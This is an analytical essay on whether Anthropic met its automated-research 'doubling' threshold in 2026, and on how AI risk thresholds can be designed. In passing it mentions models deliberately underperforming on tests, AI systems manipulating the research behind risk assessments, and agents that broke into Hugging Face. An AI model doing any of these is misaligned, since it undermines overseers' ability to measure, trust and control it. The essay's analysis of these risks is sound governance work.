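Most AI thresholds are worded so loosely that nobody can say how far a model is from crossing them. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is numerical, and in the summer of 2026 one of the company's own indicators stood at 1.97 against a limit of 2. But to decide whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, people still had to agree on what to compare the pace of progress with and how sure they needed to be.

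### What counts as a doubling

Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is for a model to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. According to Zinner, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, describes that model as not close to being able to do this.

The other way is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which is the doubling test. It has four conditions:

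1. Anthropic observes, or expects, AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the baseline rate.
2. The pace is double each of two baselines. One is the rate Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to the research. The other is the fastest progress it has seen under those conditions over at least three generations of models.
3. Automated research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
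4. If the trend continues, it seems likely to make progress faster still.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. The policy gives the example of a developer that normally triples its computing power and triples the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a ninefold gain. Two such years would produce an 81-fold gain, so the developer meets the test if it achieves that gain in one. An 18-fold gain is twice the usual annual gain but only about 1.3 times the baseline rate. At 1.97 times the baseline rate, the gain would be about 76-fold.

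Anthropic warns that this is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity. In its example, if computing power still only triples, algorithms must supply the remaining 27-fold gain. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithms would have to improve at three times their old rate.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extends the calculation to include the computing power researchers need to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the supply of experiments doesn't grow any faster, researchers have to work nine times as fast to triple the rate at which algorithms improve. By the same arithmetic, working five times as fast would multiply the overall pace by only about 1.6.

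Cotra estimates that researchers must work 4 to 9 times faster to double the overall pace at first, and perhaps 10 times faster after several months, because they use up the easy ideas sooner. She calls this estimate very uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times faster. That fits her estimate, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

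### How Anthropic redefined the test

In March 2025, Anthropic split its automated research threshold into two levels. The lower was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher was a dramatic acceleration. By July 2026, the policy no longer included the entry-level test. The closest test to it is replacing the entire research staff, which is far harder to meet.

Anthropic changed the wording again on 2 April 2026 to make the threshold "better reflect our underlying intent". It said that version of the policy mostly made clarifications, but acknowledged that the changes to this threshold were partly substantive. It did not list the threshold changes in its record of changes.

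On 8 July, Anthropic addressed a case that had come up in discussion. Suppose an index of AI capability has been rising by 16 points a year. Growth in computing power then slows, so the index would rise by only 8 points a year without AI's help, but with AI's help it still rises by 16. AI has doubled the pace from what it would otherwise have been, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold. The threshold is meant to detect the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which better AI produces better AI ever faster. If other factors kept slowing progress as quickly as AI sped it up, the existing trend would continue. Anthropic added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

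The July change made the test harder to meet. Its timing invites suspicion, because Anthropic's next risk report covered its models up to 15 July and the change took effect only a week before that date. But the change probably didn't affect the result, because Anthropic's overall pace was rising and the company declared the threshold met four months later anyway.

The loss of the entry-level test may matter more. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), by August Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products. Writing code is only part of an entry-level researcher's job, but if the old test still applied, Anthropic would have had to explain why it hadn't crossed that threshold.

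### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its risk report in mid-August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company saw signs of acceleration in automated research. In the public version of the report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at "not yet" a factor of 2, and Benzinga reported that Anthropic did not believe its research was moving twice as fast.

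The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought it was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

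METR is right about this. Anthropic's statement was accurate as a best guess, but a reader who hears "not yet" can't tell whether the figure is 1.2 or 1.97. The European Central Bank's old formula, "below, but close to" 2, would have been better. Secrecy doesn't explain the omission, since the sentence about plausibly exceeding 2 contains no research methods and became public in November anyway. A company with a single-number threshold is tempted to report only whether it is above or below that number.

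METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. These views are compatible, since someone who leans against a claim may still give it a 40% chance. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify how likely a doubling has to be before the company "expects" it.

### METR's estimate and its spread

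On 5 November, the same day as its review of the risk report, METR published a broader study. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried it out. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees inside Anthropic. They interviewed staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

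Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last column of the table applies each figure to the policy's ninefold example, assuming the index rises by the same amount for each ninefold gain.

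| METR's estimate | Pace compared with earlier trend | Ninefold yearly gain becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2 | 81-fold |
| Figures that would not have surprised METR | 1.3 to 3 | 17-fold to 729-fold |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 | 65-fold |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 | 27-fold to 470-fold |
| Anthropic's index, other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 | 11-fold to 585-fold |
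| Including models from all developers | 1.4 | 22-fold |

The 95% interval is 1.3 wide, more than 40 times the gap between 1.97 and 2. Taken at face value, it implies roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. But it understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty varies, and METR found that most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

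The estimate also depends on when the faster trend began. In April, Anthropic estimated the speed-up at 1.86 if the trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, and at 4.28 if it began with Opus 4.6. Later models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9. He adds that someone who could see only the released models could still argue that Mythos was a one-off step and that the rate of progress had otherwise not changed.

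Different estimates also produced opposite headlines. In August, a private figure of 1.97 was reported as "not yet" twice as fast. In November, AP (2026) reported a main estimate of 1.9 as "around twice as quickly". The two figures come from different measures and don't show a large speedup, but anyone who followed only the news would have concluded that Anthropic had sped up a great deal in three months.

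### Double of what?

METR's factor of 2 uses a different baseline from the one in Anthropic's policy. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a stretch before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger than it is. If the index is now rising by 30 points a year, the pace is 2 times a baseline of 15 but only 1.7 times a baseline of 18. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers raises a similar doubt. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

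Another question is how much of the acceleration is due to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. Non-AI factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Zinner quotes Anthropic as saying in August that it was fairly confident something other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed its models had been "a key factor" in keeping progress fast.

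An 80% share easily satisfies the condition that AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, but it may not satisfy the condition about baselines. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, then progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. The actual pace is only 1.67 times that. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also estimate that AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

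Whether this matters depends on what Anthropic means by the rate it would "expect" without AI. A pace of 2 is enough if it means the rate had the old trend continued, but the pace would have to reach about 2.7 if it means the rate of today's company, with its current staff and computers but little help from AI. The first reading fits the policy better, because the second would make the separate condition about AI's share nearly redundant. But two people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether Anthropic had met the threshold.

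Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study, concluded from the published assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She and the researchers who leaned towards thinking it had not don't necessarily disagree, because she was judging where Anthropic stood in the autumn and they were judging where it stood on 15 July.

### What the redactions hid

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely.

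The redactions heavily affect the parts of the test that require judgement. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI is behind most of the continuing acceleration, which bears on the third condition. Mowshowitz notes that it also redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears on whether progress will speed up further. Anthropic also withheld some forecasts for future models, which bear on whether it should "expect" a doubling. The public material is mainly the benchmark trend, which is evidence for the first condition but provides little evidence about the others.

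Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and the officer responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is stronger here than it would be for most thresholds. If the danger is that AI progress becomes too fast to control, publishing the methods behind an acceleration could help other developers accelerate too.

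The drawback is that outsiders have to take METR's word, "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it. Many did, including Lifland and colleagues, who moved their forecasts for AI that can replace the best human researchers into 2027 after reading METR's conclusions. Even complete access might not have settled the matter, because METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

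### From "may imminently meet" to met

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It revised its prospectus, the document that describes a company and its risks to investors, twice in about two weeks.

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had in the past failed to notice one until afterwards, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
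| 10 November | It had "made a determination that we have met this threshold" |

Anthropic based the determination on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner found that in the same revision Anthropic deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Yet in the Mythos 5.2 system card, dated the day before, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the system card covers one model and the prospectus covers the direction of the whole company.

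Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page by 12 November. Someone who followed the company's safety publications but not its financial filings could easily have missed that it had crossed its most important threshold.

Investors can sue over misleading statements and omissions in a prospectus, which gives the determination some credibility. But investors may also have welcomed the determination. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of Anthropic's business plan. The threshold that marks a danger in one document therefore marks commercial success in another. A central bank has no such mixed motive when it admits that inflation has exceeded its target.

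### Acting on a forecast

Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. Benchmark scores reflect research done months earlier, and a faster trend becomes clear only after several more models. If the pace of progress has doubled, a developer that waits six months for confirmation will make a year's worth of progress at the old rate in the meantime. This is a practical concern, because Anthropic admitted that it had missed an acceleration before.

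Benchmarks may also be getting less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

Central banks act on forecasts for a similar reason. The Bank of England publishes its forecasts, so outsiders can check them later. But Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when it expects it, so nobody outside the company will be able to tell whether the forecast behind its determination was good.

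A trigger that depends on expectations also gives the company more discretion. In November, Anthropic used that discretion to declare the threshold crossed, although its current models did not establish this, and took on new obligations as a result. Another company could use the same discretion to avoid such obligations by slightly lowering its forecast.

### What Anthropic has to do now

Once it meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to:

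- complete "moonshot" security projects that aim to protect its models against the best-resourced attackers in the world;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour, by people or by AI systems;
- test its models' behaviour and goals systematically, in part by examining their internal workings;
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders in its established bug bounty programmes combined;
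- report on all of this, with review by at least one independent expert body.

None of these measures requires Anthropic to stop or slow down. The policy sets no deadline for them, although the company's separate roadmap gives dates for some goals. In its November filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold and promised further reports. It publishes a full risk report every three to six months, so the next is due by about mid-February 2027.

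Anthropic also recommends much higher standards for the industry as a whole, which it does not promise to meet unilaterally. At this threshold, a developer should be able to argue strongly that neither attackers backed by leading states nor its own staff, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also treat its evidence with suspicion, because AI systems may by then produce much of the research behind its risk assessments and could manipulate that research.

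External review is one of the firmer obligations, but it has a gap. Anthropic must obtain a full review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that crosses the automated research threshold. In November, Anthropic declared the threshold met without naming a model that had crossed it. On a literal reading of the policy, the compulsory review may not apply until Anthropic names one, even though the list of planned measures includes external review as soon as the company meets the threshold.

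Under the policy, Anthropic sends the report to a reviewer within a week of sending it to the board, redacting only what the law or its legal rights require, and asks for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic let METR review part of its August report, although this rule did not require a review because Anthropic had not designated any model as having crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's promises to delay development also depend on the term "highly capable". The promise that applies when Anthropic is ahead of its rivals also covers a model that it "will imminently develop". That wording seems to cover a company that has declared the threshold met based on future models. But for the promise to apply, Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and under the policy Anthropic makes that judgement itself.

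## What carries over: four ways to write an AI threshold

Anthropic and METR spent months working out whether one figure was above or below 2. Central banks rarely have this problem, because a statistics office publishes the inflation rate. This is one of five differences between inflation targets and AI thresholds, and each changes which lessons carry over.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Inflation that rises above target can fall again. When an oil shock fades, inflation often comes back towards 2% even if the central bank does little, which is why a tolerance band makes sense. AI capability mostly rises. A developer that tolerates a reading slightly above its limit isn't waiting out a bad month, because its next model will probably score higher still. An interval around an AI limit is therefore useful mainly for gaining time, and it has to lie below the limit. (The doubling test is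 a partial exception, since the pace of progress could slow again, but the abilities gained in the meantime would remain.)

This difference also affects credibility. The public can check a central bank's promise against a new inflation figure every month, or 120 times in ten years. A developer crosses each threshold only once, so outsiders get few chances to learn whether it keeps its promises. The findings about how forecasters react to long runs of misses therefore have no real counterpart in AI.

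An AI threshold needs a ceiling but no floor, because nobody needs to worry that a model is too weak to help build a weapon. A central bank with a 2% inflation target, by contrast, also wants to avoid 0%. In the theory of a capped central bank, a ceiling alone is likewise the recommended rule when the bank is tempted in only one direction. Some of the evidence for point targets therefore doesn't apply to AI. A single number draws inflation forecasts towards it, which helps when everyone wants inflation to be there, but nobody wants AI models to gather just under a danger line. A published number is still useful for AI because it gives outsiders an agreed point at which to object.

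A precise threshold is worth little if the only people measuring against it benefit from a low result. Statistics offices usually gain nothing from reporting low inflation, but a developer that tests its own model may gain billions from a low score. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five company frameworks written between 2023 and early 2025. They argue that competition pushes companies to avoid honest estimates of the total risk. They also point out that a test shows only the least a model can do, since better prompting or further training may bring out more, and a capable model may deliberately underperform. They expect superintelligent AI to end in disaster, but their point about tests doesn't depend on that.

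Some errors in AI may be irreversible. A central bank that lets inflation reach 5% can bring it down again, though some people will lose their jobs, but a developer can't recall a model that someone has stolen and copied. In Barro and Gordon's model, people punish the bank after it breaks its promise and later forgive it. Such punishment is a poor deterrent if the harm could exceed what the developer can pay, so a developer has to act before it is sure. It can still respond to some mistakes afterwards, as OpenAI did when it tightened its monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

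Finally, New Zealand can keep its inflation near 2% whatever Australia does, but one AI developer's restraint doesn't remove a danger that another creates. A rival's behavior may therefore give a developer an honest reason to abandon a promise, or just a convenient excuse, and outsiders will struggle to tell which. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung warn that if each company counts only the risk it adds to what it expects from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A threshold that rivals can check is more useful here than one that only its author can interpret.

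### The same test under four rules

A developer could write its threshold as a single number, as a range with no trigger inside it, as a limit with an early trigger below it, or as a duty to make a new argument each time for why its models are safe enough. To compare these options, suppose the limit is a pace of progress of 2.0, and the developer's test is right on average but has a standard deviation of 0.3. These figures are illustrative but realistic. METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for its main analysis implies a standard deviation of about 0.33.

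For the range, suppose that the developer announces 1.5 to 2.5 and has to act only when a reading goes above the top.

| Rule | Acts at a reading of | Fails to act when the true pace is 2.0 | Fails to act when the true pace is 2.3 | Acts needlessly when the true pace is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | 2.0 | 50% | 16% | 0.4% |
| Range with no trigger inside | 2.5 | 95% | 75% | Almost never |
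| Limit with early trigger | 1.5 | 5% | 0.4% | 16% |
| Case argued afresh | No fixed reading | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge |

Of the three rules with fixed readings, only the early trigger would have required action at 1.97. Under the single number, that reading passes, even though this test, with no other information, leaves a 46% chance that the true pace is above 2.

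### A single number and where it comes from

The best argument for a single number is that everyone can see it and notice if it changes. Lawyers have long debated a similar choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 100 km/h is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. The rule is easier to apply, but it catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, such as a person driving at 95 km/h in fog.

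The law professor Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so rules are better suited to situations that come up often. A speed limit, for example, applies to millions of drivers. Developers release far fewer frontier models, and each differs from the last, which favours a standard. But when a driver disputes what was reasonable, a court decides, whereas under most frontier safety frameworks the developer judges its own conduct. That is a strong reason to prefer a rule even where a standard would fit the facts better.

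A number also needs a justification. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable (a risk threshold), use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They think risk thresholds are more principled, but that nobody can yet estimate risks reliably enough to base decisions on risk thresholds alone.

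Suppose society will accept at most a 1-in-1,000 chance per year that a model leads to a certain kind of attack. If ten groups attempt one each year, the model can raise each group's chance of success by at most about 1 in 10,000. The developer then looks for the test result that would correspond to that increase and makes it the capability threshold. But if experts think there could be anywhere from 1 to 100 groups, the acceptable increase ranges from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. The calculation then shows what the threshold depends on but doesn't give a single value for it.

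Koessler and colleagues also want companies to state increases in risk in absolute terms. Heart attacks kill far more people than sharks do, so the same percentage rise in both would mean many more extra deaths from heart attacks. Similarly, a model that doubles a tiny risk may matter less than one that raises a large risk by a tenth.

### A range that admits ignorance

Nobody knows whether danger begins at 1.8, 2.0 or 2.4. A developer that announces a range acknowledges this uncertainty and doesn't have to pretend that 1.97 and 2.03 are meaningfully different. Ehrmann's results offer some support for ranges, since central banks with target intervals lost less credibility after repeated misses than those with point targets.

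Safety regulators also use ranges. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the UK nuclear industry treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, which differ by a factor of 100, operators must keep reducing the risk until further reductions are no longer reasonably practicable.

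Without such a duty, a range is just a limit at its upper end. New Zealand's inflation expectations stayed near the top of the target range for years, and an AI developer would have more reason to drift upwards than the Reserve Bank did. In the example, a model truly at 2.0 would trigger no action 95% of the time. A developer that is unsure whether danger starts at 1.5 or 2.5 should start acting at 1.5, which turns the range into a limit with an early trigger.

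### Guard bands and speeding tickets

JCGM (2012), a guide from an international committee on measurement, explains the usual ways to handle uncertain readings when checking manufactured goods. The simplest is to accept any item whose measured value is within the limit. When a reading is right at the limit, this decision has about a 50% chance of being wrong.

An inspector can instead accept only items that measure inside the limit by some margin, which the guide calls a guard band. A common width is twice the standard deviation of the measurement error. If the errors follow a bell curve, an item accepted under that rule has at most a 2.3% chance of actually breaking the limit. In the AI example, the rule would put the trigger at 1.4.

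Police often use a guard band on the other side. Suppose a radar gun has an error of 2% and the speed limit is 100 km/h. An officer who wants to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue a ticket only at 107 km/h or more. This protects innocent drivers but lets a few speeding drivers get away. Applied to AI, the speeding-ticket rule would require 99.9% confidence that a model is over the limit before anyone acts. With a standard deviation of 0.3, that means waiting for a reading of about 2.9.

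The width of the band depends on how bad it is to miss a model over the limit compared with raising a false alarm. If a miss is *R* times as bad, the developer should act once the chance that the model is over the limit exceeds 1/(1 + *R*). In the example, this gives the following triggers.

| How much worse a miss is than a false alarm | Act when the chance of being over the limit exceeds | Trigger |
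|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | 2.0 |
| 20 times | 4.8% | 1.5 |
| 100 times | 1% | 1.3 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 1.1 |

JCGM leaves this choice to business or policy, since no measurement can settle it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that some people will accept more needless audits, while others will accept a larger number of dangerous systems escaping scrutiny. The burden of false alarms falls on the developer, but much of the harm from a missed dangerous system falls on the public, so a developer left to choose will tend to set the trigger too high.

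A catastrophe would be far more than 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary round of tests. But most models over the limit wouldn't cause one, and a trigger at 1.1 would go off about 63% of the time for a model truly at 1.2. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) warns that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the standard. Even with a trigger at 1.5, about 60% of the alarms would be false if nine models out of ten were truly at 1.2 and the tenth were at 2.0.

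The solution is to make the first response less disruptive. After an early trigger, the developer could run a second test, monitor the model more closely and prepare safeguards, but halt only on stronger evidence. If the developer averages two independent tests, a trigger at 1.5 misses a model at 2.0 only 1% of the time, and false alarms for a model at 1.2 fall from 16% to 8%. A less disruptive response is also easier to keep up when rivals aren't holding back.

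All of this depends on the test being unbiased. The guide assumes that whoever does the measuring has already corrected for known systematic errors. Suppose a model holds back during tests, so that its average reading is 0.3 too low. The early trigger then misses a model at 2.0 about 25% of the time, and the single number misses it 84%. The margin still helps, but repeating the same test wouldn't, because the model would hold back again.

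### Trip settings in nuclear plants

Nuclear plants have automatic systems that act when a measurement such as pressure reaches a set level. US rules require operators to choose that level so that the system corrects the problem before the plant exceeds its safety limit. The US nuclear regulator's guidance, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (NRC, 2021), describes how to allow for instrument error in setting that level.

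Suppose pressure has to stay below 100, the gauge may read 3 too low, and pressure can rise by another 4 before the protection takes effect. The operator has to set the trip at 93 or lower. An AI developer also needs to allow for both measurement error and delay. If stronger security takes four months to install and the pace of progress is rising by 0.6 a year, the developer needs an extra 0.2 of margin for the delay. The trigger, set at 1.5 to allow for test error alone, should then drop to 1.3.

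The nuclear regulator endorses an industry standard under which the allowance for each random error should cover at least 95% of cases, with 95% confidence. Operators with too little data to calculate that must use a cautious upper estimate and record their reasons. Anthropic, by contrast, dropped its sixfold buffer in 2024 because nobody could determine from the science how large the buffer should be. The nuclear standard shows that it's possible to state a margin even with poor data, though nuclear engineers know far more about what makes a reactor fail than anyone knows about AI.

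Errors also add up to more when they all go in the same direction. An instrument might drift by 0.25% of its range every six months and go two years between calibrations. If it always drifts in the same direction, the total error is 1%. If each drift is random, some cancel out, and the standard formula gives 0.5%. Errors in AI tests are more likely to resemble the first case, because most of the tests' known weaknesses make models look less capable than they are.

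ISA's *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2000), an earlier edition of the standard, notes that drifting settings led to many reports of abnormal events. Settings most often drifted out of compliance because they had too little margin. Some operators had set the trip exactly at the limit, as a developer does when it publishes a single number and acts only there. Others had set it so close to the end of the instrument's scale that after a small drift the trip could never go off. A developer that sets its trigger at 99% on a benchmark runs a similar risk, because a few faulty questions could keep even the most dangerous model from reaching that score.

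The comparison is limited because a reactor's protection system acts automatically, while an AI developer's staff and executives usually have to decide that the trigger applies, often when a product launch is waiting. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also recommends safety margins for AI and calls for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. Someone still has to write down what happens at the lower number, and Anthropic has not yet done so for automated research.

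### Arguing the case each time

A fixed test can go out of date within months. When Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, it explained that they might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger required. A developer that makes a fresh case each time can use the best evidence then available.

This approach can also shift the burden of proof to the developer, who then has to show that a model is safe enough, so doubt counts in favour of more safeguards. That matters in a field such as biology, where Anthropic's test results have become ambiguous. A developer making an honest argument has to admit that doubt, which a fixed passing score would have hidden.

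The difficulty is who judges the argument. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and says the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. For now, its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally make the final decision on its risk reports. A company that both writes and judges the argument can keep revising until it is satisfied. If each draft of a weak argument has an independent one-in-five chance of convincing the judges, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five drafts will convince them.

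Putting numbers into the argument would help. Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate the total risk, including from dangers they haven't thought of, even if the first estimate is a guess. Readers can compare a stated 2% with next year's figure and ask why it changed, whereas "acceptably low" can mean 0.1% one year and 5% the next without anyone noticing.

Fresh arguments are also hard for other people to rely on. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes flexibility as version 3.0's basic design principle and says the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The main benefit of an inflation target is that unions and firms can plan around it. An employee deciding whether to join an AI company, or a rival deciding whether to hold back, can't do the same if the argument hasn't been written yet.

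A developer could combine these designs. For example, it could publish an early trigger at 1.5 that requires it to make a case, and a limit at 2.0 above which an outside body must accept that case. The case would address whatever the numbers leave out.

### How small revisions add up

Suppose a developer relaxes a limit of 2.0 by 5% ten times. The changes compound to raise the limit by 63%, to 3.26. But the first change is only 0.1, a third of the test's standard deviation, so an opponent would have trouble showing that it made any practical difference, and would have the same trouble with the second.

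An early trigger doesn't prevent this if it moves with the limit. A trigger set at three-quarters of the limit starts at 1.5. After six relaxations it is at 2.01, above the original limit of 2. The developer can still truthfully say it keeps a 25% safety margin.

A limit can also weaken without being revised. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that most frontier safety frameworks judge a new model by what it adds to the AI already available, which can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. If ten successive models each add 10% to the danger from the one before, the last is 2.6 times as dangerous as the starting point. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. A fixed comparison date, such as the ones in Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology thresholds, avoids this.

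Revisions should also be measured from a fixed starting point. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of each version of its policy, which is more than many companies do, but readers who want to know how far the policy has moved since 2023 have to add up the changes themselves. A developer could publish a running total and require outside approval once a limit was more than, say, 10% looser than the original. Under that rule, a second 5% relaxation would need approval, because the two compound to 10.25%.

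A running total works best for numerical thresholds, because nobody can say by what percentage a developer has relaxed "significantly help". Even when the threshold is a number, such as 2 times a baseline, the developer can keep the 2 and change the baseline. An outside reviewer would therefore have to compare the definitions as well, perhaps by applying the old and new wording to the same models and checking whether the verdict changes.

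### Outside measurement, explanations and delays

Whichever design a developer chooses, it has to persuade people that it will apply the threshold honestly. Of the usual proposals for doing this, outside measurement has the best support. In theory, people can punish a broken promise only if they can see it, and the public relies on statistics offices to see whether inflation promises are kept. Cross-country studies can't show how much official inflation figures help, because nearly every country in them had such figures. The AI evidence is thinner, but METR's work at Anthropic is a useful case, because the public learned how close the figure was to 2 only through an outside group that had seen the private report.

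Under Anthropic's policy, a reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in the company, its success shouldn't depend entirely on working with such companies, and its experts need to know how tests can mislead. These conditions are sensible, but the reviewer still mostly judges evidence the developer has produced, whereas a statistics office collects its own prices. The closest equivalent in AI would be an outside body that ran its own tests on the model, with enough access and computing power to find abilities the developer had missed.

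The evidence for publicly explaining a miss is weaker. Surveys of European consumers suggest that explaining a target can make people trust it more, but the British open letters show that a central bank can explain itself for years while inflation stays too high. An explanation is mostly useful as a record that people can check later. For AI, a miss would include discovering after release that a test had understated a model's abilities, or crossing a threshold before the safeguards were ready. US nuclear operators must notify the regulator if an automatic safety system doesn't work as required, then review what happened and record the results. AI developers could report failed tests in the same way, even if no one was harmed.

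The third proposal is a delay before revisions take effect, and there is little direct evidence for it. The argument for it is time inconsistency, because a developer is most tempted to loosen a rule when the rule is about to constrain it. Anthropic has to publish a new version of its policy no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no notice. It narrowed its security standard eight days before first applying it, and changed the doubling test a week before the date its next risk report covered. If each change had taken effect 30 days later, the old rule would still have applied both times. In the first case, Anthropic would have had to meet the older security standard or hold back Claude Opus 4 for about three weeks.

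A delay should apply only to looser rules, because a developer that discovers a danger should be able to tighten its rules the same day. The delay wouldn't stop a company that expects to reach a threshold in six months and loosens it early enough, though outsiders would at least have a chance to object before the change mattered. But a developer would sometimes have to follow a rule for a month after learning that it was pointless.

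Thresholds can change often without leaving the decision to the developer alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that any threshold written into audit requirements has to be able to change, since a measure that works today may not work a year from now. The NRC normally requires an operator to get a licence amendment before changing a setting written into its licence. But it can approve a method of calculation once, and the operator can then use that method to revise its settings without asking each time. An AI regulator could likewise approve how a developer calculates its margin from test error and lead time. If the tests improved, the developer could then reduce its margin without seeming to make an excuse.

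Mengesha makes a more ambitious proposal for a public registry where developers and others file dated plans for what they will do if certain events occur. A developer might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. Nobody has tried this with frontier AI, and the bond would have to be large. If pausing would cost a developer $500 million and it had a 50% chance of being caught breaking its promise, a bond of less than $1 billion wouldn't deter it. The trigger would also have to be clear enough for an outsider to decide whether the developer had lost the bond, which would be far easier with a reading of 1.5 on a named test than with "significant" help.
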